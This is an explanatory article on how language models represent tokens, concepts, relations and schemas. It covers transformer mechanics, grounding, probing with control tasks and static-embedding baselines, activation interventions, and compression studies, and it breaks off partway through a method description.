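# Grounded representations in AI reasoning: how language models encode concepts, relations and schemas

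## What is an internal representation, and what are its levels of abstraction?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It is a neural network, which means it is built from many simple numerical operations. It converts the text into vectors (long lists of numbers), changes those vectors step by step, and computes its prediction from the result. An internal representation is a pattern in these vectors that carries information about something, such as whether a noun is plural, whom a pronoun stands for, or which of two events came earlier. Researchers study internal representations to find out what information a model can use when it answers a question, and why its answer is sometimes wrong.

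### One prompt through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A short prompt can show how they work: "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol. Who is Carol's grandmother?" The answer is Alice, although neither statement mentions a grandmother.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units a model processes and predicts, such as a word or a piece of one. The prompt has 16 tokens if every word, punctuation mark and possessive ending counts as one. Real tokenizers often cut more finely, and in odd places. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Whether a name is a single token depends on the name and the tokenizer. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem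 and Rafiei, 2026) checked 497,583 first names from a Florida voter register against 12 tokenizers. Of these, 23,095 were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and only 4,052 in all 12. "Emily" may be one token where "Emilee" is two, "Emi" and "lee". So "Beth" is one token or several, depending on the model.

Each token in the model's vocabulary has its own row in a large table of numbers, the embedding matrix, and that row is the token's first vector. Both occurrences of "Beth" therefore start with the same vector. This first vector resembles a static embedding, an older kind of representation that gives each word one fixed vector, learned from which words occur together. The static embedding of "bank" is the same whether the word means the edge of a river or a financial firm. In the prompt, Beth appears once as a daughter and once as a mother, and the model's layers have to add that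 difference to the vectors.

A layer is a block of computation that the model applies at every token position, and the layers run one after another. The vector at one token position in one layer is called an activation. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe each layer as adding two vectors to a running vector, one from attention and one from a feed-forward block.

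Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the model computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the vector with a learned matrix. It then compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and converts the comparisons into weights:

aᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and add up to one. For example, if there were only three positions, with scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights would be about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The model takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by one more matrix and adds the result to the vector at position i. Each layer runs several such attention heads in parallel.

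Since j never exceeds i, information moves only forward through the text. The activations at the first "Beth" depend only on "Alice has daughter Beth", so they cannot encode the fact that Beth has a daughter. The activations at the second "Beth" can depend on the whole first statement, and those at "grandmother" can depend on both statements.

The feed-forward block processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues report a common interpretation in which the first matrix acts as a set of pattern detectors and the second holds the vectors that the model adds when a detector responds.

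After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, here the question mark, by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. For a correct one-word answer, "Alice" must have a higher probability than "Beth" and every other token. To write longer text, the model adds the chosen token to the end of the input and repeats the process.

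*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) points out that the two statements affect the answer only through the activations at their tokens and the keys and values that the model computes from those activations. A model that writes out intermediate steps before answering gets new activations at the new tokens, but it has to compute those from the earlier keys and values too.

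Training sets the numbers in all these matrices, which are the model's parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers start with random parameters and have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, adjusting the parameters after each batch to make the correct tokens more probable. Post-training adjusts the same parameters further, using example answers, human feedback or verifiable rewards. In the human feedback procedure that Millière and Buckner describe, people rank several responses to a prompt. Developers use the rankings to train a separate reward model that predicts the quality of a response, then tune the language model towards responses that score well. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The parameters then stay fixed in ordinary use. What a model has learned about grandmothers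 in general is therefore in its parameters, whereas the information that this Alice has a daughter Beth is only in the activations that the prompt produces.

### Tokens, concepts, relations and schemas

We can describe the prompt at four levels, each ignoring more of the wording than the one below it. At the lowest level, "Beth" is one or more tokens. Replacing it with "Bethany" may change the tokens, even if both names refer to the same woman.

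A concept is a representation that groups many different wordings or instances as the same kind of thing. For example, a model has a concept of Beth if it represents "Beth", "Alice's daughter" and "Carol's mother" as the same individual, even though these phrases share almost no tokens. The general idea of a person is also a concept, with Alice, Beth and Carol as instances.

A relation is a represented link between two things. "Has daughter" links Alice to Beth and, in the second statement, Beth to Carol. The link has a direction, since Beth being Alice's daughter does not make Alice Beth's daughter. The same link can also be worded differently, as in "Beth is a daughter of Alice", which puts the names in the opposite order.

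A schema is a structure of roles and relations that can take new entities. Here it is a family of three generations with open places, in which X has daughter Y and Y has daughter Z. X is Z's grandmother only because Y fills two roles, as X's daughter and as Z's mother. Replacing Alice, Beth and Carol with Daisy, Eve and Fiona leaves the schema unchanged.

Binding means attaching a particular entity to a role. The prompt binds Alice to X, Beth to Y and Carol to Z. "Carol has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Alice" contains the same words and fits the same schema, but it binds Carol to the top role and Alice to the bottom one. A model could have a correct schema and still give the wrong answer because it bound the names incorrectly.

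This ladder is a way of describing models. It is not a list of their parts, and nobody should expect to open a transformer and find a component labelled "grandmother". A little algebra, which Ferrando and colleagues give, shows one reason. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂. Insert any rotation O after the first step and undo it before the second:

xW₁W₂ = (xW₁O)(O⁻¹W₂)

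The output is identical, although the individual numbers in the middle can all be different. Such a network doesn't need a single number to represent Beth, because a pattern across many numbers works equally well. The nonlinear function inside the feed-forward block removes this freedom for the units it acts on, which makes those units more likely to be individually meaningful. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out more generally that a high-level algorithm often fits a trained network only after such a change of coordinates, so whatever carries a representation can be quite abstract.

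Layers do not match levels of abstraction one to one. Each layer adds to the same running vector, so a single activation at "Beth" can carry information about the name, the person and her place in the family. Qin and colleagues tested Gemma-3-27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model from 2025, on family-tree prompts and found that the key-value pairs tying names to roles were spread broadly across the layers. They describe the overall organisation in terms of symbols and links, and stress that this description is approximate.

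### Two senses of grounding

So far this section has described vectors without connecting them to anything outside the model. Grounding is the connection that makes a representation refer to something in the world, not only to other symbols. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the grounding problem in 1990 by imagining someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Each entry leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to.

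In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) extend the symbol grounding problem to vectors and separate several meanings of "grounding" that are often conflated. Referential grounding connects a representation to what it stands for, as the word "Paris" and a map of Paris are both connected to the city. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to perception and action, as when the concept "football" is tied to the look of the pitch, the sound of the ball and the movement of a kick. Relations among words differ from both because they connect a word only to other words, as when learning that bachelors are unmarried men helps to fix what "bachelor" means.

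People can refer to things they have never perceived, such as Julius Caesar, whom nobody alive has seen. Perceptual input may also not be enough for reference. A model might link its vector for "dog" to a vector it computes from photographs of dogs, but both vectors are internal states of the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this link does not explain how the photographic vector comes to be about dogs.

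The family in the prompt is invented, so "Alice", "Beth" and "Carol" refer to nobody. The answer is still correct because it follows from the statements. Much reasoning can likewise succeed without referring to any particular individual. But "daughter" and "grandmother" are words for real relations between people, and philosophers disagree about whether a model trained only on text can mean those relations when it uses the words.

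### Present, used, and about the world

Someone who says that a model "represents" who the grandmother is may mean that the information is present in the activations, that the model uses it, or that it is about the world. People often take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Presence is a matter of statistics. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines it through mutual information, the amount by which knowing an internal state R reduces uncertainty about a feature z:

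I(R; z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H stands for entropy, a measure of average uncertainty. Suppose the grandmother is Alice in half of a set of prompts and Daisy in the other half. Before anyone looks inside the model, the uncertainty about who she is equals one bit. A state inside the model carries one bit of information if it always differs between the two cases, because it removes all of that uncertainty, and none if it varies independently of the grandmother. Carrying information is a weak requirement. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age although no cognitive system is involved.

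Information can also be present in a form that is hard to use. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of signals leaving the retina. These contain information about which object a person is looking at, but they need much more processing before a simple decoder can read it. They add that even useful information in a convenient format may have no effect on what a system does. A representation is inert when its information can be read from a model's activations but the model does not use it for the task at hand.

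Showing that a system uses information therefore requires causal evidence. Yetman requires that the system be able to exploit the information, that doing so enable reliable behaviour towards the relevant feature, and that the internal state help cause that behaviour. The state's content must also matter to its effect. A map of Toronto can soak up spilled milk, but what it shows about the streets plays no part in that. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed closely related criteria. One of them, as paraphrased in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Mutual information has no room for error. Suppose a model's activations wrongly put Beth in the top place and it answers "Beth". The statistics describe only which states occur with which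 prompts. The state counts as a mistake once we suppose that its job is to keep track of the grandmother.

A state can meet all of these conditions and still represent only text. Yetman deliberately takes no position on whether models represent features of the wider world or merely features of text. The distinction hardly matters for an invented family, but it does for a sentence such as "Lyon is south of Paris". A model might use a vector very effectively to predict what people write about the two cities, and it could still be unclear whether the vector is about the cities or about the writing.

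The main question is which failures of reasoning come from what the representations leave out. In some systems the answer is certain. For example, averaging the static embeddings of all the words in "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" into a single vector discards their order, so the reversed family, with Carol at the top, gives exactly the same vector. No later computation on that vector can determine whether Alice or Carol is the grandmother. A transformer's activations do depend on word order, so this proof does not apply to its errors. If a transformer wrongly names Beth as the grandmother, the answer alone does not reveal the cause. The activations may lack the link between the two statements, they may bind the names to the wrong places, or they may contain everything needed and the fault may lie in the computation that follows.

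## How can anyone tell what a model represents?

An activation consists of thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether they link Alice to Carol. Researchers use two kinds of tool to find out. A probe, which is a simple predictor trained to read a property from activations, tests whether information is present. A causal intervention tests whether the model uses that information, by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. One well-studied case, a map of the world inside a language model, shows how both tools can give misleading results.

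### Reading a map out of Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for representations of places and dates in Llama-2, a 2023 family of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their data included the names of 39,585 places with their latitudes and longitudes, and the names of 37,539 historical figures with their years of death.

They first ran each name through the model and saved the activation at its last token in every layer. For a single layer this gives a table A, with one row per name and one column for each number in the activation (4,096 columns in the smallest model). A second table, Y, holds the true coordinates. A linear regression then finds the weights W that best turn A into Y, by minimising

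‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second term penalises large weights, because a regression with thousands of columns can otherwise fit accidents of the training names. The last step is to apply W to names that the regression has never seen and compare the predictions with the truth. The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average. Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

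R² on held-out places was 0.881 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.896 for the 13-billion one and 0.911 for the 70-billion one. For year of death it was 0.785, 0.804 and 0.835. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. When Gurnee and Tegmark replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, the best score for places rose only to 0.926, so a linear probe can read most of this information.

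### What a good score leaves open

The probe may have learned the task itself, rather than reading the answer from the model's representations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how serious this problem could be in ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For comparison, they built a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it the same in all contexts, so "dog" might always be tag 17. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag.

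A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The probe with a hidden layer could therefore have reached most of its score on the real tags by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer of a model seems to represent parts of speech better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity, at 31.4.

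Low selectivity means only that we cannot tell whether the probe exploited something irrelevant, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. It does not prove that the information is absent. The control is also questionable because a random tag is still a function of the word, and activations usually encode which word they belong to. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed instead measuring roughly how many bits are needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations, and reported that this measure requires less tuning of the probe.

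A good control has to match the particular shortcut a probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two open models from 2024, to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5.

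A probe may also read a property that merely correlates with the one of interest, and random labels don't rule this out. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this concern about their own work. Suppose Llama-2's activations contain a separate yes-or-no signal for each country but no information about where the countries are. The regression could multiply the "in Norway" signal by Norway's latitude, multiply the "in Kenya" signal by Kenya's, and add up the results. Its predictions would look like a map, but the geometry would come from the researchers' labels.

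To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probes' training data. For each place in that country, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. An error of 0 is ideal and 0.5 is chance. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned the geometry, and they could not rule out a hierarchy of regional signals that ignores national borders.

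### The same test with static embeddings

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much of the map can be recovered without a language model. The study kept the same names, regression and train-test split, but replaced each activation with the average of the static embeddings of the words in the name. For example, "Caspian Sea" became the average of the vectors for "Caspian" and "sea". Anything a probe can read from these averages is available from word associations alone.

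Across three sets of static embeddings, R² was between 0.50 and 0.59 for coordinates and between 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death. Word associations can therefore predict about half of the variation in where places are and when people died. Some of these associations are unexpected. Names of eastern places have vectors close to those of British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while names of western places are closer to "UCLA" and "Purdue".

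Llama-2 still does much better. Barenholtz reproduced the original result for the 7-billion-parameter model almost exactly, with 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. One possible reason for Llama-2's advantage is that an averaged vector cannot distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz tested this with Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a single vector, trained to predict the words around links to the article and the other articles linked with it. This entity vector is also static, but it belongs to a particular place or person. Barenholtz compared the representations on held-out names that have an entity vector. Pythia-2.8B is another open model from 2023. The correlation between predicted and true values, after subtracting the average for each country or century, is written as r.

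| Representation | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Latitude within countries: r | Median error (km) | Year of death: R² | Within centuries: r | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 |
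| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 | 758 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 |

Entity vectors close most of the gap. They match Pythia on R² for coordinates and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2 on year of death. The comparison favours them somewhat, because each name has already been matched to the correct entity and because the vectors come from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. They are also less precise than R² suggests. Their typical error on places is about twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama-2's.

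Most of the transformers' advantage comes from putting names in the right country or century. Knowing only each place's country, and guessing the average position of places there, would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the models. Knowing only the century of each death gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding, largely because an error of a few decades is tiny on a scale of nearly 2,800 years. The correlations in the table show that every representation orders items poorly within countries and centuries.

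The probe may cause part of this poor ordering. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. R² fell almost to zero, but the within-country correlation for latitude rose from 0.35 to 0.55, so the activations contain finer geographical information than the ordinary probe used. That probe is fitted to minimise error over the whole globe, and ordering the towns of Norway correctly reduces that error very little.

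Holding out whole continents was a much harder test than holding out countries. Predictions from every representation were worse than guessing the average of the missing coordinates, with an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude in Llama-2-7B. When Barenholtz held out whole periods of history, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but below zero for the static vectors tested. So the transformers may have something slightly closer to a timeline, although the effect is small.

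The same method works on claims about inner states. Averaged static vectors separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 open language models. The static vectors also picked the correct emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of stories whose author was told never to name the emotion. A story that leaves out the word "grief" still contains other words that usually appear with it.

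Barenholtz leaves open whether language models have maps. Llama-2's advantage could come from richer word associations or from something different in kind, and the comparison cannot fully separate the two. The largest model tested also had only 7 billion parameters. The proposed rule for future studies is to run every probe on static embeddings of the same items too, and to report both the size of the model's advantage and what it consists of. This baseline cannot show whether a model uses the information a probe finds.

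### Changing the activations

Researchers can swap, add or remove parts of an activation. Suppose the model processes the family prompt twice, once with Alice at the top and once with Daisy. A researcher copies an activation from the Daisy run into the same place in the Alice run. If the answer changes to Daisy, the copied activation was sufficient to change it. But a whole activation carries everything that differs between the two prompts, including the bare name, so the swap doesn't reveal which part mattered. Swapping only a few directions is more precise, but it can also mislead. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that such a swap can change the output through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, which makes it look as if the researcher had edited the right feature.

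Adding means pushing an activation h along a chosen direction v:

h′ = h + αv

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, found directions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2024, for relations such as "above" and "left" in sentences like "The cup is above the table". They then added one of these directions just before the model answered a question about where an object was. The answer matched the added direction in 446 of 600 trials (74.3%). The rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% for "behind". They conclude that the model uses this spatial representation, but the result may have a simpler explanation. Because they added the direction just before the answer and scored it by matching words, a direction that only made the word "above" more likely would pass the test for "above" without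 representing space.

Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on single neurons, the units inside a feed-forward block. In Llama-2-7B they found one whose value varies with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a prompt saying that a work "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron at different values, which changed the decade the model predicted. Setting a different, location-sensitive neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after a phrase about one of the tallest active volcanoes. These effects are evidence that the model uses what the neurons encode, and Barenholtz's comparison does not address that evidence. However, they involve only a few neurons, not the whole map that the probe reconstructs.

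Removing is the most natural test of whether a model needs some information. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the usual edit subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

If a model still performs well after researchers delete a representation, they often conclude that the model wasn't using it. Jiang uses an activation that stores the same fact twice, h = (y, y), to show why this inference fails. If a probe reads the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. Because y is still available, the model's continued success is no evidence that it could do without y. A drop in performance would also be ambiguous, because the later computation might depend on the particular coordinate that the researcher deleted.

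Jiang observed this in small four-layer networks trained on tasks such as parity, in which the network tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a fresh probe recovered the original accuracy in nearly every case. Deleting one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9% on parity and on a second task, composing permutations. Jiang then removed one direction after another until a new probe performed at chance or the procedure reached a limit. In nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, the network depended on representations that had looked inert. Removing these directions reduced its above-chance accuracy by between 78% and 98%, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 4%.

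The repeated method often failed to remove all the readable information from fine-tuned versions of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M before reaching the limit. It also makes information unreadable only to linear probes. One of the small networks still solved parity perfectly well after a fresh linear probe's accuracy had fallen to chance, perhaps because the network stored the answer in a nonlinear form.

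### Readable from the start, with little effect

Information can be easy to read from a model's activations long before anyone can use it to control the model. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight pretraining checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 143,000. On four families of controlled tasks, Xun measured how well a probe could read the correct answer from the activations, how well the model's own output scores distinguished that answer, and whether adding the probe's direction changed those scores more than adding random directions did.

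The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000. The models' own answers improved much later. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of the output scores started at 0.524 and passed 0.9 only at the last stage, when it reached 0.909. Adding the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. It was harmful in four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps. It helped in the fifth, the largest model at step 8,000, but that effect had disappeared by step 16,000, even though the signal along the probe's direction in that model grew 57-fold over training.

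The claim in the paper's subtitle, that representations "become readable before they become causal", is stronger than these results support. The direction never became reliably causal, even by the end of training, so the study shows a gap between readability and causal effect but not that the gap closes. The measurements were also coarse for large models. The largest effect in the study was 0.016, below the noise levels that Xun reports for the two largest models (0.029 and 0.033). As in Jiang's two-coordinate example, a model might also use the answer along a different direction from the one the probe found. Xun tested only a single additive edit, and a smaller replication on the OLMo-2 models counted as only weak support under rules fixed in advance. The study does show that near-perfect probe accuracy is a poor guide to whether pushing along the same direction will change behaviour.

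### A graded standard of evidence

These problems suggest four grades of evidence for the claim that a model represents something.

| Grade | What researchers need to show | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe predicts the property on held-out items and clearly beats a suitable control task | The probe reads a correlated property |
| Decodable beyond word associations | The probe does better on activations than on static embeddings of the same items, and the advantage concerns the property itself | The representation is inert |
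| Causally used | Changing the representation changes the output as predicted, and comparable random changes do not | The edit promotes a particular word or works only in one format |
| Used in new tasks | The same edit, fixed in advance, has the right consequences in tasks that played no part in finding it | The representation is about text and not about the world |

The second and third grades are separate requirements. A model could rely heavily on a representation that contains only word associations, and that representation would pass the causal test but fail the baseline. The grades also apply to candidate representations that researchers find without labels, for example with sparse autoencoders, because finding a direction does not show what the model does with it.

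Llama-2's map clearly meets the first grade. It partly meets the second, since the model beats even entity vectors on places, but much of its advantage comes from getting the country right. Evidence for the third comes from the effects of individual neurons, but there is no test of the coordinates as a whole. Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Barenholtz tested the fourth. An experiment could shift the model's representation of Lyon to the north of Paris, then ask the model which city has longer summer days and which direction to drive from one to the other. If the model uses a map, both answers should change. Models trained on board-game moves are easier to test this way because the rules determine exactly what should follow from each edit.

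## What does a model keep and what does it discard when it compresses text?

An activation has a fixed length whether the text before it is one word or several thousand, so it has limited room for detail. Training favours details that help to predict the rest of the text. A compression method is lossy if it discards some details for good. For example, an MP3 leaves out frequencies that people usually can't hear, and a JPEG leaves out slight differences in colour. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a language model is lossy compression too, and that models which compress better also perform better. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, LeCun and colleagues, 2025), which builds on the same theory, claims that models compress more than people do, but finds no link between compression and performance.

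### Rate, distortion and the information bottleneck

Rate-distortion theory goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. The rate R is the number of bits a representation keeps about its source, and the distortion D measures how much it loses. The best representation minimises R + λD, where λ sets the weight given to distortion. Somebody has to decide what counts as distortion, which for music might be any difference a listener can hear.

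The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 2000, defines the loss through a prediction task:

min I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

X is the input, Z is the representation computed from it, and Y is what Z has to predict. In a language model, these are the text so far, the activations and the text that follows. I is mutual information, so I(X;Z) is the number of bits Z carries about the input, and I(Z;Y) is the number it carries about the continuation. The weight β, which is zero or more, sets how many bits about the input are worth keeping to gain one bit about the continuation. "Min" means choosing the way of computing Z from X that minimizes the whole expression.

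Suppose the family prompt comes in four equally likely versions. The grandmother is either Alice or Daisy, and the statements say either "has daughter" or "is the mother of". The input then contains two bits, one for the name and one for the wording. If Y is the grandmother's name, these are the scores of four possible representations:

| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
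| Name and wording | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |
| Name only | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Wording only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only the name is always better than keeping everything, and it is better than keeping nothing when β is above 1. Keeping only the wording compresses the input just as much as keeping only the name but is useless for the task.

The name-only representation isn't enough to answer the question "Which phrase did the text use?", so what a model can safely discard depends on Y. In pretraining, Y covers the continuations of every kind of text, so even the wording is often worth some of the model's capacity. A distinction that rarely affects what people write next is worth less, even if a particular reasoning problem depends on it.

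### Human categories in a model's vectors

Shani and colleagues digitised three classic psychology datasets, two by Eleanor Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978). These record which categories people put things in and how typical they find each member. For example, people consider an orange a more typical fruit than a squash. The combined data have 1,049 items in 34 categories. The comparison covered more than 40 models of up to 72 billion parameters, from BERT (2018) to small DeepSeek-R1 models (2025).

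The researchers got a vector for each word in context by putting it in the sentence "This is a ___" and averaging the activations over the word's tokens. They then used k-means to sort the vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. K-means starts with one centre per group, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

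Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measured how well the models' groups matched the human categories, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. At each model's best layer, AMI was about 0.55, so the models' groups resemble the human ones but are far from identical. Word2Vec and GloVe, two static embeddings from 2013 and 2014, scored about as well as the best layers of modern models. By the graded standard in the previous section, this agreement is decodable but doesn't go beyond word associations.

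In large models, the layers still contribute to the agreement with human categories. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, had an AMI below 0.04 on all three datasets when the researchers used only the rows of its embedding matrix. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored between 0.16 and 0.27 on the same test. Larger models agreed better with the human categories in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, but not in English. Shani and colleagues attribute this advantage to the smaller amount of training text in those four languages.

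The models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each item's vector and the vector for its category name, for example between "robin" and "bird". Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They then checked whether the items with higher similarity were the ones people found more typical. The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models. For Llama 3 70B, it was about 0.15 with the input embeddings, but between −0.11 and 0.05 at the layer that matched the human categories best. Word2Vec reached 0.35 to 0.44.

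Shani and colleagues conclude that the models miss the graded structure of human concepts. That would be surprising, because a 2013 embedding with 300 numbers per word captures some of it. The weak correlations may instead mean that cosine similarity is a poor way to read a large model's activations. Cosine similarity combines every coordinate of the vectors, including any that encode the surrounding sentence or the likely next token, so typicality could be present along a few directions and hardly affect the result. A probe trained on some categories and tested on others could distinguish these explanations.

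### Do models compress more than people do?

To compare the efficiency of human categories with that of the models' groups, Shani and colleagues combine a complexity term with a distortion term. The complexity term is the mutual information between the items and their groups:

I(X;C) = log₂|X| − (1/|X|) Σ |C_c| log₂|C_c|

Here |X| is the number of items, |C_c| is the number in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. Identifying one item out of eight takes log₂8 = 3 bits. If the items form two groups of four, identifying an item once its group is known takes 2 bits, so the group label accounts for 3 − 2 = 1 bit. With groups of six and two, identifying an item within its group takes (6 × log₂6 + 2 × log₂2)/8, or about 2.19 bits on average, so the label accounts for about 0.81. With eight groups of one, the label accounts for all 3 bits, and with a single group of eight, it accounts for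 none.

This term depends only on the sizes of the groups. Putting four birds in one group and four fruits in the other costs 1 bit, but so does mixing them at random. Any difference in meaning has to come from the distortion term, which is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The total score is

L = complexity + β × distortion

with β set to 1. A lower L counts as a better trade-off. The k-means groups had a lower L than the human categories in every comparison, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively while people keep richer, less compact concepts.

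The result depends on which vectors the researchers used to score the human categories. The paper defines distortion on the items' embeddings and describes no separate space for people, such as one based on similarity ratings, so the researchers apparently scored both groupings on the model's own vectors. K-means searches for groups with low distortion in that space. The human categories come from people who never saw the vectors, so they very likely have higher distortion than the k-means groups, whatever the model has learned.

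An invented example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose an embedding gives each word a single number, which happens to track how rare the word is. "Robin" and "apple" are both at 0, while "ptarmigan" and "quince" are both at 4. People would group the two birds and the two fruits. Each group would have its centre at 2, so every item would have a squared distance of 4 from it, and L = 1 + 4 = 5. K-means would group the two common words and the two rare words, with no distortion and L = 1. This second grouping has a much better L, although it loses the difference between a bird and a fruit.

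Something like this seems to happen in the actual data. The static embeddings had a lower L than both the activations in context and the human categories. But the groups from Llama 3.1 70B's static embeddings barely matched the human categories, so their lower L can't come from representing the same concepts more efficiently.

Low distortion does not guarantee a lower L, because L also includes a complexity term. For ten groups, that term is largest when they are equal in size, at log₂10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so uneven groups from k-means have an advantage over evenly sized human categories. But the sizes of the human categories depend partly on how many examples the psychologists put on their lists, which has little to do with how people compress the world.

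Shani and colleagues acknowledge that their measures capture only part of human conceptual thought. A fairer comparison would score the human and model groupings in a space that neither was fitted to, or show that models also lose distinctions in tasks where people keep them. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky gave models random artificial systems of colour names, which changed as the models repeatedly learned them from examples in the prompt. The systems became more efficient by the information-bottleneck measure, as human systems do. But only Google's Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of near-optimal trade-offs found in human languages, while the other models settled on simpler systems. These results are consistent with Shani and colleagues' claim that many models favour simple categories, but they contradict the idea that human categories are generally inefficient.

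### Expansion and compression during pretraining

Conklin and colleagues start from the information bottleneck itself and measure the model's activations on ordinary web text. Their method has four steps:

1. Scale every activation to length one, so that only its direction matters.
2. Compare it with 100 random directions and use softmax to turn the similarities into 100 weights.
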